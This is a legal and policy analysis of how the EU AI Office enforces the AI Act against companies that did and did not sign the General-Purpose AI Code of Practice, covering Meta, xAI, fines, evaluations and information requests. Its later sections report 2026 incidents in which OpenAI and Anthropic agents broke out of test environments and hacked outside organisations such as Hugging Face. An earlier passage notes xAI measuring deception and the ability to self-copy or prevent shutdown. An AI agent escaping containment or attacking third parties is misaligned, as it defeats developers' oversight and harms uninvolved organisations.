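| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open, with conditions | Only if the licence qualifies and the model has no systemic risk |

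Muse Glimmer is the simplest case. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and redistribution. The model has 30 billion parameters, so by the rule of thumb for training compute it would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold. That is unlikely for a small model distilled from a larger one. Meta therefore probably does not have to give the AI Office technical documentation for it. Meta still had to publish a training summary, and has done so.

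Muse Spark Open is much harder to classify. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026). It would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. In its summary for the original Muse Spark, Meta reported more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio, or more than 30 trillion if the three do not overlap. If Muse Spark Open was trained on a similar amount of data, it is probably close to the threshold or above it, especially since compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data also counts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date.

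The answer also matters to companies that adapt the model. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider takes on the systemic-risk duties too. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at more than a third of the original training compute, so ordinary fine-tuning would fall far short. A European company planning a modification that large would want to know how Meta classifies the model before starting work.

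Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the exemption is designed around the split Meta has chosen. Wang had said that Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models, citing safety and capabilities. The argument holds for Muse Glimmer, but for Muse Spark Open only if that model falls below the threshold, since otherwise Meta gains no legal benefit from opening the weights.

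Constantin's earlier article on Muse Wonder also suggested that Meta's duties under the Act would depend on whether it published the model's weights. That is almost certainly wrong for a model that Meta places at the frontier. Such a model would very likely carry systemic risk, and Meta would then have the full set of duties whether the weights were open or closed, as Constantin had explained a month before in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

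The exemption rightly excludes systemic-risk models. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but neither the company nor the Commission can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so the time to find problems is before release. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework. Under that framework, the company updates its public report when a closed model becomes open.

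The exemption therefore does little to make it easier for Meta to stay outside the Code. It reduces paperwork for the company's smaller models, but Meta must show by its own means that its larger models, which give the AI Office the most reason to worry, comply with all of Articles 53 and 55.

### Why xAI signed only one chapter

xAI announced its decision on X, its own social network, at the end of July 2025. It said it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it considered other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. The company did not explain in the post which copyright measures it had in mind.

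Its later documents suggest that it has moved closer to some of them. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in the EU in July 2026, it said little about copyright. xAI wrote in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that it respects opt-out signals, but its only example was that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. This example does not cover newspapers or photographers whose work is on other websites.

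The company published a fuller version on 12 August, ten days after enforcement began. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), SpacexAI added that it follows instructions not to train its models on crawled web content. It also wrote that it uses the American government's list of "notorious markets" for piracy to help decide whether to exclude websites that have "persistently and repeatedly" infringed copyright.

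This resembles the Code's measure on infringing websites, but signatories must exclude the sites that European authorities have identified, while xAI consults an American list and treats it as only one signal. A European publisher could reasonably object that a site can harm it without coming to the US government's attention. xAI still does not name robots.txt or any other opt-out protocol, so the AI Office would need to ask which instructions xAI's crawler recognises.

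The timing suggests pressure from the start of enforcement, but a model release could also explain the update. xAI updated the summary on the day it released Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. Under the Guidelines, later development by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so xAI had a reason to revise the existing form anyway. But it went well beyond adding the new training data, giving more detail on its licensed material, synthetic data and crawled sources.

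xAI has resisted disclosure in the United States as well. It is challenging a Californian law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, arguing that the information is a trade secret and that the state is taking its property, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law. The EU summary mostly asks for broad categories, which may be why xAI was willing to publish it. The technical documentation under Article 53 is more sensitive, but it goes to the authorities on request and stays confidential.

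### Which route applies to each duty

xAI's signature covers the four duties in Article 55 and nothing else. For transparency and copyright, the company is in the same position as Meta:

| Duty | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Alternative means, unless the open-source exemption applies | Alternative means |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Alternative means, unless the exemption applies | Alternative means |
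| Copyright policy | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| Training summary | The AI Office's template | The AI Office's template |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Alternative means | The Safety and Security chapter |
| Notification of systemic risk | The Act's own procedure | The Act's own procedure |
| Representative in the EU | Not needed when the provider is Meta's Irish company | EDSR, in Tallinn |

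Like NVIDIA, xAI answered "No" to the training summary template's question about signing a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs. The question concerns only the copyright commitments, so the answer is consistent with xAI having signed the safety chapter. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, misread it to mean that xAI had not signed the Code at all.

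xAI probably loses little more than some convenience by not signing the transparency chapter. As a signatory of the safety chapter, it already has to keep detailed descriptions of its models' architecture, evaluations and safeguards. It could use much of this material for its technical documentation, but would still need to add details such as energy use and the origin of its training data. It could also fill in the Code's Model Documentation Form without signing the transparency chapter.

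Copyright is harder for xAI because the safety chapter contains nothing it could reuse. The company has to justify its whole copyright policy to the AI Office, and what it has published so far would only be a start.

xAI has taken on the most where it signed, because the safety chapter contains nearly all of the Code's reporting deadlines and its rules on outside testing. The public version of its safety policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dismissive of some loss-of-control scenarios, such as a superintelligent AI escaping its developers, which it calls speculation. xAI nevertheless measures its models' tendency to deceive and to flatter users, because these traits might make a loss of control more likely. It also tracks hacking abilities that a model would need to copy itself or prevent a shutdown.

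The AI Office does not have to accept xAI's view of how likely these scenarios are. Signatories must assess loss of control as a systemic risk, so xAI has to test for it properly even if it considers the danger remote. The evidence of whether it adheres to this requirement is in reports that outsiders cannot read.

### Who holds xAI's signature

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and its legal name has changed. On 8 July 2026 it gave the provider of Grok as xAI LLC. In the August version of the summary, the provider is SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", with the same address in Palo Alto and the same representative in Estonia.

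A company that changes its name remains the same legal person, so the signature should still bind it. However, it is unclear which company signed in 2025, because the European Commission lists the signatory only as "xAI", which could mean xAI LLC or another company in the group. If another company signed, the provider of Grok may not have made the commitments. The AI Office has the signed form and can check this in minutes, and a new form would remove any doubt. Without a new signature, the commitments do not extend to SpaceX, which would matter if the group moved Grok to a different subsidiary.

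The public reports on the Signatory Taskforce do not show whether xAI takes part. If xAI attended the July 2026 meeting, which also covered web crawlers, it heard how the AI Office interprets a chapter it had refused to sign.

### What the AI Office can see of each company

The AI Office should know considerably more about the safety of xAI's Grok than about that of Meta's Muse. xAI owes the Office reports under the Code, so the Office can tell when one is missing. It has no agreed schedule for Meta's reports, unless it has settled one with Meta privately, so it may not notice a gap in its information.

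The AI Office has much more similar information about the two companies on copyright and training data. Both have published a training-data summary and have to explain the rest by alternative means. xAI's August summary is somewhat more informative than Meta's, and AIAL gave Grok 4.5 a C for usefulness and Meta a D+.

The public may see more of Meta's safety work than the Code would have required Meta to show. Meta publicly reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the "high risk" level before safeguards. If Grok had a similar result, xAI would have to include it in a Model Report for the AI Office, but might publish only a summary. Meta, however, chose what to include in its report, and the AI Office would have to ask for anything Meta had left out.

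## Where signing matters in investigations and fines

The Commission has the same legal powers over every provider. It can demand documents from Google, which signed the Code, and from Meta, which did not. It can also test either company's models, order changes and impose fines. Signing mostly affects how the Commission chooses to use these powers, but when it sets the size of a fine, the Act requires it to consider the company's commitments under the Code.

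### The same powers over both groups

Four articles of the Act contain the main powers:

| Power | Legal condition | Mention of codes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information (Article 91) | Anything beyond the documentation under Articles 53 and 55 must be necessary for assessing compliance | None |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the information from Article 91 is insufficient or the Office is investigating systemic risk | None |
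| Request corrective measures (Article 93) | The measures are "necessary and appropriate"; for risk mitigation, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern | None |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to comply with one of the requests above | Commitments count when the Commission sets the amount |

Under *Article 89*, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office may also monitor providers' compliance, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". The Office can therefore check whether signatories follow the code, but the provision gives it no additional power over them.

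The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and does not distinguish signatories from non-signatories. Its fifteen articles and annex never mention codes of practice. The word "signatory" appears once, referring to lawyers and experts who sign confidentiality terms before reading the Commission's file. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

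The same procedural rules can be easier for signatories to meet. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, up from 14 in the draft (PPC Land, 2026). The reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. A non-signatory may have to use some of those pages to defend its method of compliance, which a signatory can take from the Code.

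### Requests for information

Requests for information have the lowest legal threshold. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask any provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, without suspecting a breach. It can ask for other information only if necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines.

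Signing can affect which requests for information are "necessary", because signatories usually tell the AI Office more. If a signatory's Model Report already contains its test results on cyberattacks, the Office would struggle to justify asking for them again. But if the report is late or vague, the Office has as good a reason to request information as it would if the company hadn't signed.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first tool and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. It does not limit the dialogues to signatories.

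One advantage of a formal request, even when the Commission already has the information, is that a company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a signatory on the same ground for a false statement in a Model Report sent only because of the Code. Article 101 doesn't expressly limit this ground to answers to a request, but Article 91 mentions the fine only in connection with requests. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the report and fining the company if it stood by the false statement.

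The other advantage of signing is that the time limit for a fine might expire sooner. The European Commission has five years to fine a company for a breach. A formal request restarts that period, as does an invitation to a structured dialogue, a formal step under the Act, up to a limit of ten years. Informal dialogues are not among the regulation's examples of actions that restart the period, though the list is open-ended. The time limit might therefore expire sooner for a signatory that the AI Office supervises only informally than for a non-signatory that has received formal requests. The benefit is small, because for a continuing breach the five years start only when the breach ends.

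### Model evaluations

The Guidelines warn non-signatories to expect more requests for access to their models. But Article 92 of the AI Act gives only two legal grounds for an evaluation, and refusing to sign is not in itself one of them. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before using either ground.

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, which implies that it has to request information first. A signatory that answers evasively therefore gives the Office grounds to evaluate its model, and a non-signatory can object that an evaluation is unnecessary if it has answered fully.

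The AI Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. The Act does not require a failed request for information or a suspected breach in this case, so the Office has much more discretion. It could use this ground as easily for a model from OpenAI, which signed the Code, as for one from Meta, which did not. The warning in the Guidelines is therefore most credible for the most powerful models. A company outside the Code whose models carry no systemic risk can largely protect itself by answering the AI Office's questions well.

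Outsiders can also prompt an evaluation, whether or not the company has signed. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". According to the Future of Life Institute, a majority of the panel must support an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National market surveillance authorities can also ask the Commission to act when they need help with their own work. The institute suggests that these alerts and requests may be important because the Commission has promised to trust signatories more. That seems right, since an outsider may notice a danger that isn't in the reports made under the Code.

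Once the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can ask for the source code, the weights and the same access the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to employee-level access in the draft because the standard would vary between providers. The final regulation kept employee-level access, but all access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

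That condition could help a signatory. If its Model Report includes good tests by outsiders, the Commission might need to repeat only a few of them. If a non-signatory tests its models in-house, the Commission has more to check and so has a reason to ask for wider access.

The Code may also make it slightly harder for the Commission to find independent experts. When it appoints one, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Signatories are supposed to use outside evaluators, many of whom presumably work under contract. A firm that tested a signatory's model in the spring might therefore look less independent in the autumn, even if the Commission wanted it to test a non-signatory's model. Such contracts do not disqualify an expert, but Lawfare describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

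### Corrective measures and binding commitments

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a provider that ignores the request can be fined.

The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the Commission wants a company to add safeguards, it must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. This protects non-signatories such as Meta. The Commission cannot order Meta to adopt the Safety and Security chapter just because Meta's own rules look weaker on paper. It would have to evaluate a Meta model and find such a concern, or prove a breach of Article 55 and impose a fine.

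The Act does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model, even though this is the most severe measure. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was necessary, and a court would ask why a milder one was not enough.

The Commission has more freedom on copyright. If a company's crawler ignored rightsholders' opt-outs, the Commission could ask the company to obey robots.txt, even if the company had never signed the Copyright chapter. The legal basis would be the Act's duty to respect opt-outs. The Commission could not ask the company to sign the chapter, because the Act does not require signing.

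Companies with systemic-risk models can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

Signatories and non-signatories can both use this procedure, so a company that stayed outside the Code to avoid making commitments could end up with one that is harder to leave. Suppose an evaluation finds that a Meta model has weak safeguards against cyberattacks, and Meta offers to have outsiders test every new version. If the Commission makes the offer binding, Meta cannot withdraw it on its own. If Meta then breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed. Google, as a signatory, can withdraw from the Code and its commitment to outside testing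 at any time.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must first show an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and find that the company appears to have broken the Act. A non-signatory that has told the AI Office nothing is more exposed to such measures, because its silence may itself look like a breach of the duty to show alternative means of compliance. The Commission would still have to show the urgent risk separately.

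### The highest possible fine

The ceiling on fines is the same for signatories and non-signatories. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide annual turnover | €300 billion | €20 million |
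| 3% of turnover | €9 billion | €600,000 |
| Highest possible fine | €9 billion | €15 million |
| Highest fine as a share of turnover | 3% | 75% |

The large provider in this example is roughly the size of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for which Lawfare put the ceiling at more than €9 billion. The small provider's ceiling is far lower in euros but could easily bankrupt it. Article 99 of the Act caps small companies' fines concerning AI systems at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule for model providers. A small model provider has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

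Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for hiding test results as for never running the tests. It has no lower ceiling for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, although Lawfare reports one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

It is harder to say whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention its corporate group. In competition cases, the Commission normally counts the whole group. Meta's training summaries name an Irish subsidiary as the provider. If the Commission could count only that subsidiary's turnover, the maximum fine might be much lower than 3% of Meta's worldwide revenue. The Commission would presumably argue for the group figure, since otherwise a company could limit its fines by choosing which subsidiary to name as the provider.

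### How the Code affects the size of a fine

Under Article 101(1) of the Act, the Commission must take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice". But in paragraph 96 of the Guidelines, the Commission wrote that it "may" treat commitments "implemented in line with" an adequate code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances.

The Act is stronger than the Guidelines in one way, because it obliges the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code, and the Guidelines cannot make this optional. If the Commission fined Mistral AI without considering what the company had promised and done under the Code, Mistral could challenge the decision on that ground.

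But the Act does not require the Commission to reduce the fine. The Commission could consider a company's commitments and conclude that they made no difference, or even that a broken promise made the breach worse, for instance if the company had used its signature to reassure customers. The Guidelines are more favourable to companies because they describe the commitments as mitigating. The two texts are consistent if the Commission must always consider the commitments but will normally reduce a fine only for those that the company carried out.

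The commitments probably also have to concern the duty the company broke. If the Commission fined xAI over its copyright policy, the company's record under the Safety and Security chapter should have little effect on the fine. If xAI failed to report a serious incident, the Commission would have to consider the company's commitments under that chapter.

Even without commitments under the Code, a non-signatory can cite the same conduct as a signatory to seek a lower fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. A company with good safeguards and one failure has committed a less serious breach than a company with no safeguards, whether or not it has signed the Code. So signing might reduce the fine only a little further.

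Nobody outside the Commission can calculate how much signing the Code might reduce a fine, because the Act, the Guidelines and the implementing regulation give no rate of reduction. In cartel cases, by contrast, the Commission publishes a fixed 10% reduction for companies that settle. The prospect of a lower fine is therefore a weak reason to sign the Code.

The Court of Justice has final authority over the amount of a fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it. A signatory could therefore ask the Court to give its commitments more weight, but the Court might give them less.

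### Whether the Commission can fine a broken commitment

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine. One is breaking the relevant provisions of the Act, and the other three concern the Commission's requests for information, for measures and for access to models. The Future of Life Institute argues that the "relevant provisions" probably include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, as well as the main duties in Articles 53 and 55, but even this broad reading does not cover the Code.

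The clearest example is the commitment to publish summaries of Model Reports, which has no equivalent in the Act. If a signatory sent the AI Office a full report but did not publish a summary the Code required, the Commission would have no ground to fine it.

Most commitments are closer to a legal duty. Suppose a signatory skips the outside testing it promised and has its own staff test the model. The Act allows in-house testing, so this does not necessarily breach it. But the company can no longer rely on the Code for that part of its evaluation, and has to show that its own tests are an adequate alternative. If it cannot, the Commission can fine it for failing to meet Article 55. The Commission can also fine the company for a false answer alone if it responds to a formal request by claiming that outsiders tested the model.

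Signing can also make it easier for the Commission to prove negligence. A signatory has agreed in writing to take precautions, so it will find it hard to argue that it did not know about them. A non-signatory has more room to argue that it interpreted a vague duty differently in good faith. But it loses much of that advantage if it has sent the AI Office a gap analysis, because that document lists the Code's precautions and the provider's reasons for not taking them.

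### Two providers with the same risk

Suppose two companies release similar models, and the Commission finds that both models can help unskilled attackers shut down a power grid. One company has signed the Code and the other has not. EU law requires the Commission to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to, and to keep its measures proportionate to their purpose.

The Commission has a reason to treat a non-signatory differently from a signatory in information requests if it knows less about the non-signatory's model, but only until the company has provided equally good information.

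Signing should make almost no difference to corrective measures. They exist to protect the power grid, and both models put it in the same danger. To withdraw only one model, the Commission would need a reason connected to the risk, such as the other provider's better monitoring of users or quicker way to block attackers. The signatory may have these safeguards because of the Code, but the Commission should give the non-signatory the same credit if it has them too.

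Fines are different because the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code. A non-signatory could not complain merely because a signatory received a somewhat lower fine for the same breach. It would have a much stronger case if it had taken the same precautions as the signatory and been fined, say, twice as much. The Act allows companies to show compliance by other means, and such a large difference would look like a penalty for doing so. The Commission could reply that lawmakers wanted to encourage companies to sign, but that would justify a small reduction more easily than a large one.

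Non-signatories have the least protection against unequal treatment when the Commission decides whether to open a case. The implementing regulation says the Commission "may" open proceedings, so it can talk informally to a signatory and start formal proceedings against a non-signatory. William Fry's warning about a "two-tier system" fits this situation better than it fitted the first year. EU courts do not normally cancel a justified fine because the authority wrongly spared another company. The non-signatory might get its fine reduced if it could prove unequal treatment, but it would first have to find out how the Commission had handled the signatory.

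## What the AI Office did from August to December 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Office had publicly used only one of its formal powers, the request for information. It had announced no model evaluations, corrective measures, fines or formal proceedings. Any comparison between signatories and non-signatories therefore depends on who received requests, what information they covered, and why the Commission sent them.

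### The August requests

Two days before enforcement began, Borak (2026), a reporter for MLex, wrote that the AI Office would probably start with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The Office did roughly that. Its first information requests are dated 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. A Commission spokesman said on 26 August that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

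The requests were titled "Simple request for information". The AI Office may have borrowed the term from EU competition law, under which a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a slightly stricter procedure under the AI Act. Companies are legally required to answer, but a company that doesn't gets a second request before it risks a fine for not replying.

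Some of the questions were about security. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way models are used after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

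These topics closely follow the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The AI Office can use a question about outside evaluators to check whether a signatory has kept a commitment and to help judge whether a non-signatory's own tests are an adequate alternative.

In its other questions, the Commission asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, including the duty to publish a summary of training content. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes these questions as a separate set of requests.

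The sources disagree about which set of requests went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv and Nemko Digital give that figure for the copyright requests alone, while Borak gives it for all the requests. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Most of the companies probably had to answer questions about copyright, and a smaller group questions about security, but nobody has published the size of the smaller group.

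The AI Office also set up ways to learn about problems that could make it less dependent on what providers choose to report. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

### How the Commission chose the recipients

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said these were only requests for information and that dialogue with the companies was continuing, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report. The Commission confirmed that it had recently been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but did not say whether either had received a formal request in August. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

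Still, some recipients must have been non-signatories, or at least missing from the public list of signatories. Even if all 21 full signatories and xAI received a request, at least nine other companies did too.

Nothing public suggests that the Commission chose recipients based on whether they had signed the Code, or that it asked non-signatories different questions. The only known difference is that it asked extra questions of providers whose models pose systemic risk. Google, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not, would both get the extra questions if they received requests.

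Virkkunen said some companies were left out of the security requests because of earlier close dialogue with them. This could indirectly favour signatories, since most of them meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. But a company can also talk to the AI Office without signing the Code, or sign it and have little contact with the Office.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with EU institutions to different degrees, though both had signed the whole Code. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier then said that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to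 new model*). Anthropic had, however, offered the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The choice of companies for the copyright requests is better documented. A Spanish technology blog reported that the requests went especially to companies that had neither joined the AI Office's voluntary talks nor published training summaries (TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026)). Virkkunen gave Euractiv a slightly different account, saying the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary *or* had not answered informal questions about copyright. By her account, a company could have attended every meeting and still received a request because its summary was missing.

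The blog also claims that companies outside the talks got the harshest message. Virkkunen did not say this, and it cannot be checked while the letters are confidential.

Her criteria probably covered several signatories, since AIAL could not find summaries for some models from each of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the Commission applied them consistently, it wrote to some of the largest signatories.

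The copyright requests are therefore a poor test of whether signing the Code matters, especially since the Code does not cover the training summary. The security requests would be a much better test, but outsiders know least about who received them.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic requests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

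On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office judged the documents that the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article.

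Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin on the same day. She named no companies, and the topics she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models) were those of the August requests. Some coverage still treated the speech as confirmation that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents, but at that point the claim rested on Euronews's reporting.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in a short article about its scientific panel. The panel had held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). Its experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds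 second regular meeting*).

The companies had to answer three questions:

- In which cases had their models breached containment?
- Did any of these cases affect the EU?
- What had they since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices?

The Commission did not say whether these questions were in the requests that Euronews reported or in a later set. A later set is plausible because the Euronews article appeared only five days after the panel's special meeting, but the AI Office could also have added the panel's questions within that time.

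The first question is the broadest because it covers every breach, not only those that made the news. Signatories already have to report serious incidents, but a model's escape may not count as one if it did no serious harm. The AI Office would therefore need to ask about such cases even if both companies had met all their reporting deadlines.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

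The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the plan. After reading the replies, the Commission could still decide to wait or to ask for more information. Opening proceedings would mean that it suspects a breach, not that it has found one.

### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it is placed on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, before the models were released in the EU.

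Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell of William Fry told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, lawmakers did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

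Scannell has the stronger argument here. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the course of business. A company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anyone. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but it does not show that the Act contains one.

The Commission could also cite the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent that attacks a real company's servers is operating in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agent to hack anyone.

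Bloomberg's sources suggested a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act does impose some duties before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Providers must also notify the Commission when a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen during training.

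OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably reply that "development" refers to risks that begin in development but do harm after release, such as a dangerous ability learned in training. That reading leaves Article 2(8) intact, and a court could well accept it. The Commission would answer, also reasonably, that the escape of a powerful model from its developer is one of the clearest systemic risks, and that a company already selling such models in the EU cannot ignore that risk until release.

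Whether the exemption still applied could depend largely on which models escaped. If an agent ran on a new version of a model that was already on the market, the Commission could argue that both versions were the same model under the Guidelines and that the exemption had ended long before. If it ran on an entirely new model, the companies' position would be much stronger.

OpenAI may also have weakened its own position. Euractiv reported that it notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that the Act did not apply to the hack. However, a signatory does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident, and a careful company might report one even if it doubted that it had to.

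The timing could cause a separate dispute, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began and while the good-faith year was running. The leniency promised for that year would be a weak defence so long after OpenAI signed. Still, the Commission would have an easier case if it could show that the same weaknesses in OpenAI's risk assessment continued after 2 August.

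Signing makes little difference to this. The exemption applies equally to Meta, which did not sign the Code, and OpenAI, which did. Signatories have promised to assess risks during development, so the AI Office can ask them about more, but it cannot fine them for breaking the Code alone. If a court agreed with Scannell, these promises would be the only European rules left for much of what happens before release, and no one could enforce them with a fine.

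### How the record compares with the announcement

The Commission has done some of what it announced. It promised informal cooperation first and formal powers later, and it followed that order with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also left some companies out of the August security requests because it already knew enough about them, which fits its explanation that it requests more information from companies it knows less about.

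There is less evidence for the other part of the announcement, that companies outside the Code may receive more requests. The only two companies the Commission has confirmed as recipients, and the only two reportedly under formal investigation, are both full signatories.

Signing therefore does not protect a company from scrutiny, which is evidence against at least the strongest form of the "two-tier" criticism. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will have started with two of the Code's most prominent signatories.

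But this does not show that signatories get stricter treatment, or even equal treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because their agents had hacked other organisations and both companies had disclosed it. Ignoring those incidents would have damaged the regulator's credibility, whether or not the companies had signed the Code. The Commission may also have sent non-signatories tougher requests that nobody has reported.

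Borak reported in August that models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in recent hacking incidents. If the AI Office were much stricter with non-signatories, Meta would be an obvious company to investigate, since it has signed none of the Code. There are no reports so far that the Commission has sent Meta a request about an incident or plans to investigate it.

That is weak evidence that the AI Office is not singling out companies outside the Code. Meta's incident may have been less serious or unconnected to the EU. The Commission may also have questioned Meta privately; it named OpenAI and Anthropic only after Euronews had done so.

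The other part of the announcement was that the AI Office would focus on monitoring signatories' adherence to the Code. No public document shows the Office asking a company whether it had kept a particular commitment. Much of this monitoring would happen through confidential Model Reports and Frameworks, so it could be taking place out of public view. The publicly known requests concern the Act's duties and specific incidents.

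The August requests also make it hard to see any difference between how the AI Office treats signatories and non-signatories, because it sent questions on a few common topics to many companies at once. That is a sensible way for a small regulator to find problems. Any difference is more likely to appear later, when the AI Office decides whose answers to accept and which companies to pursue.

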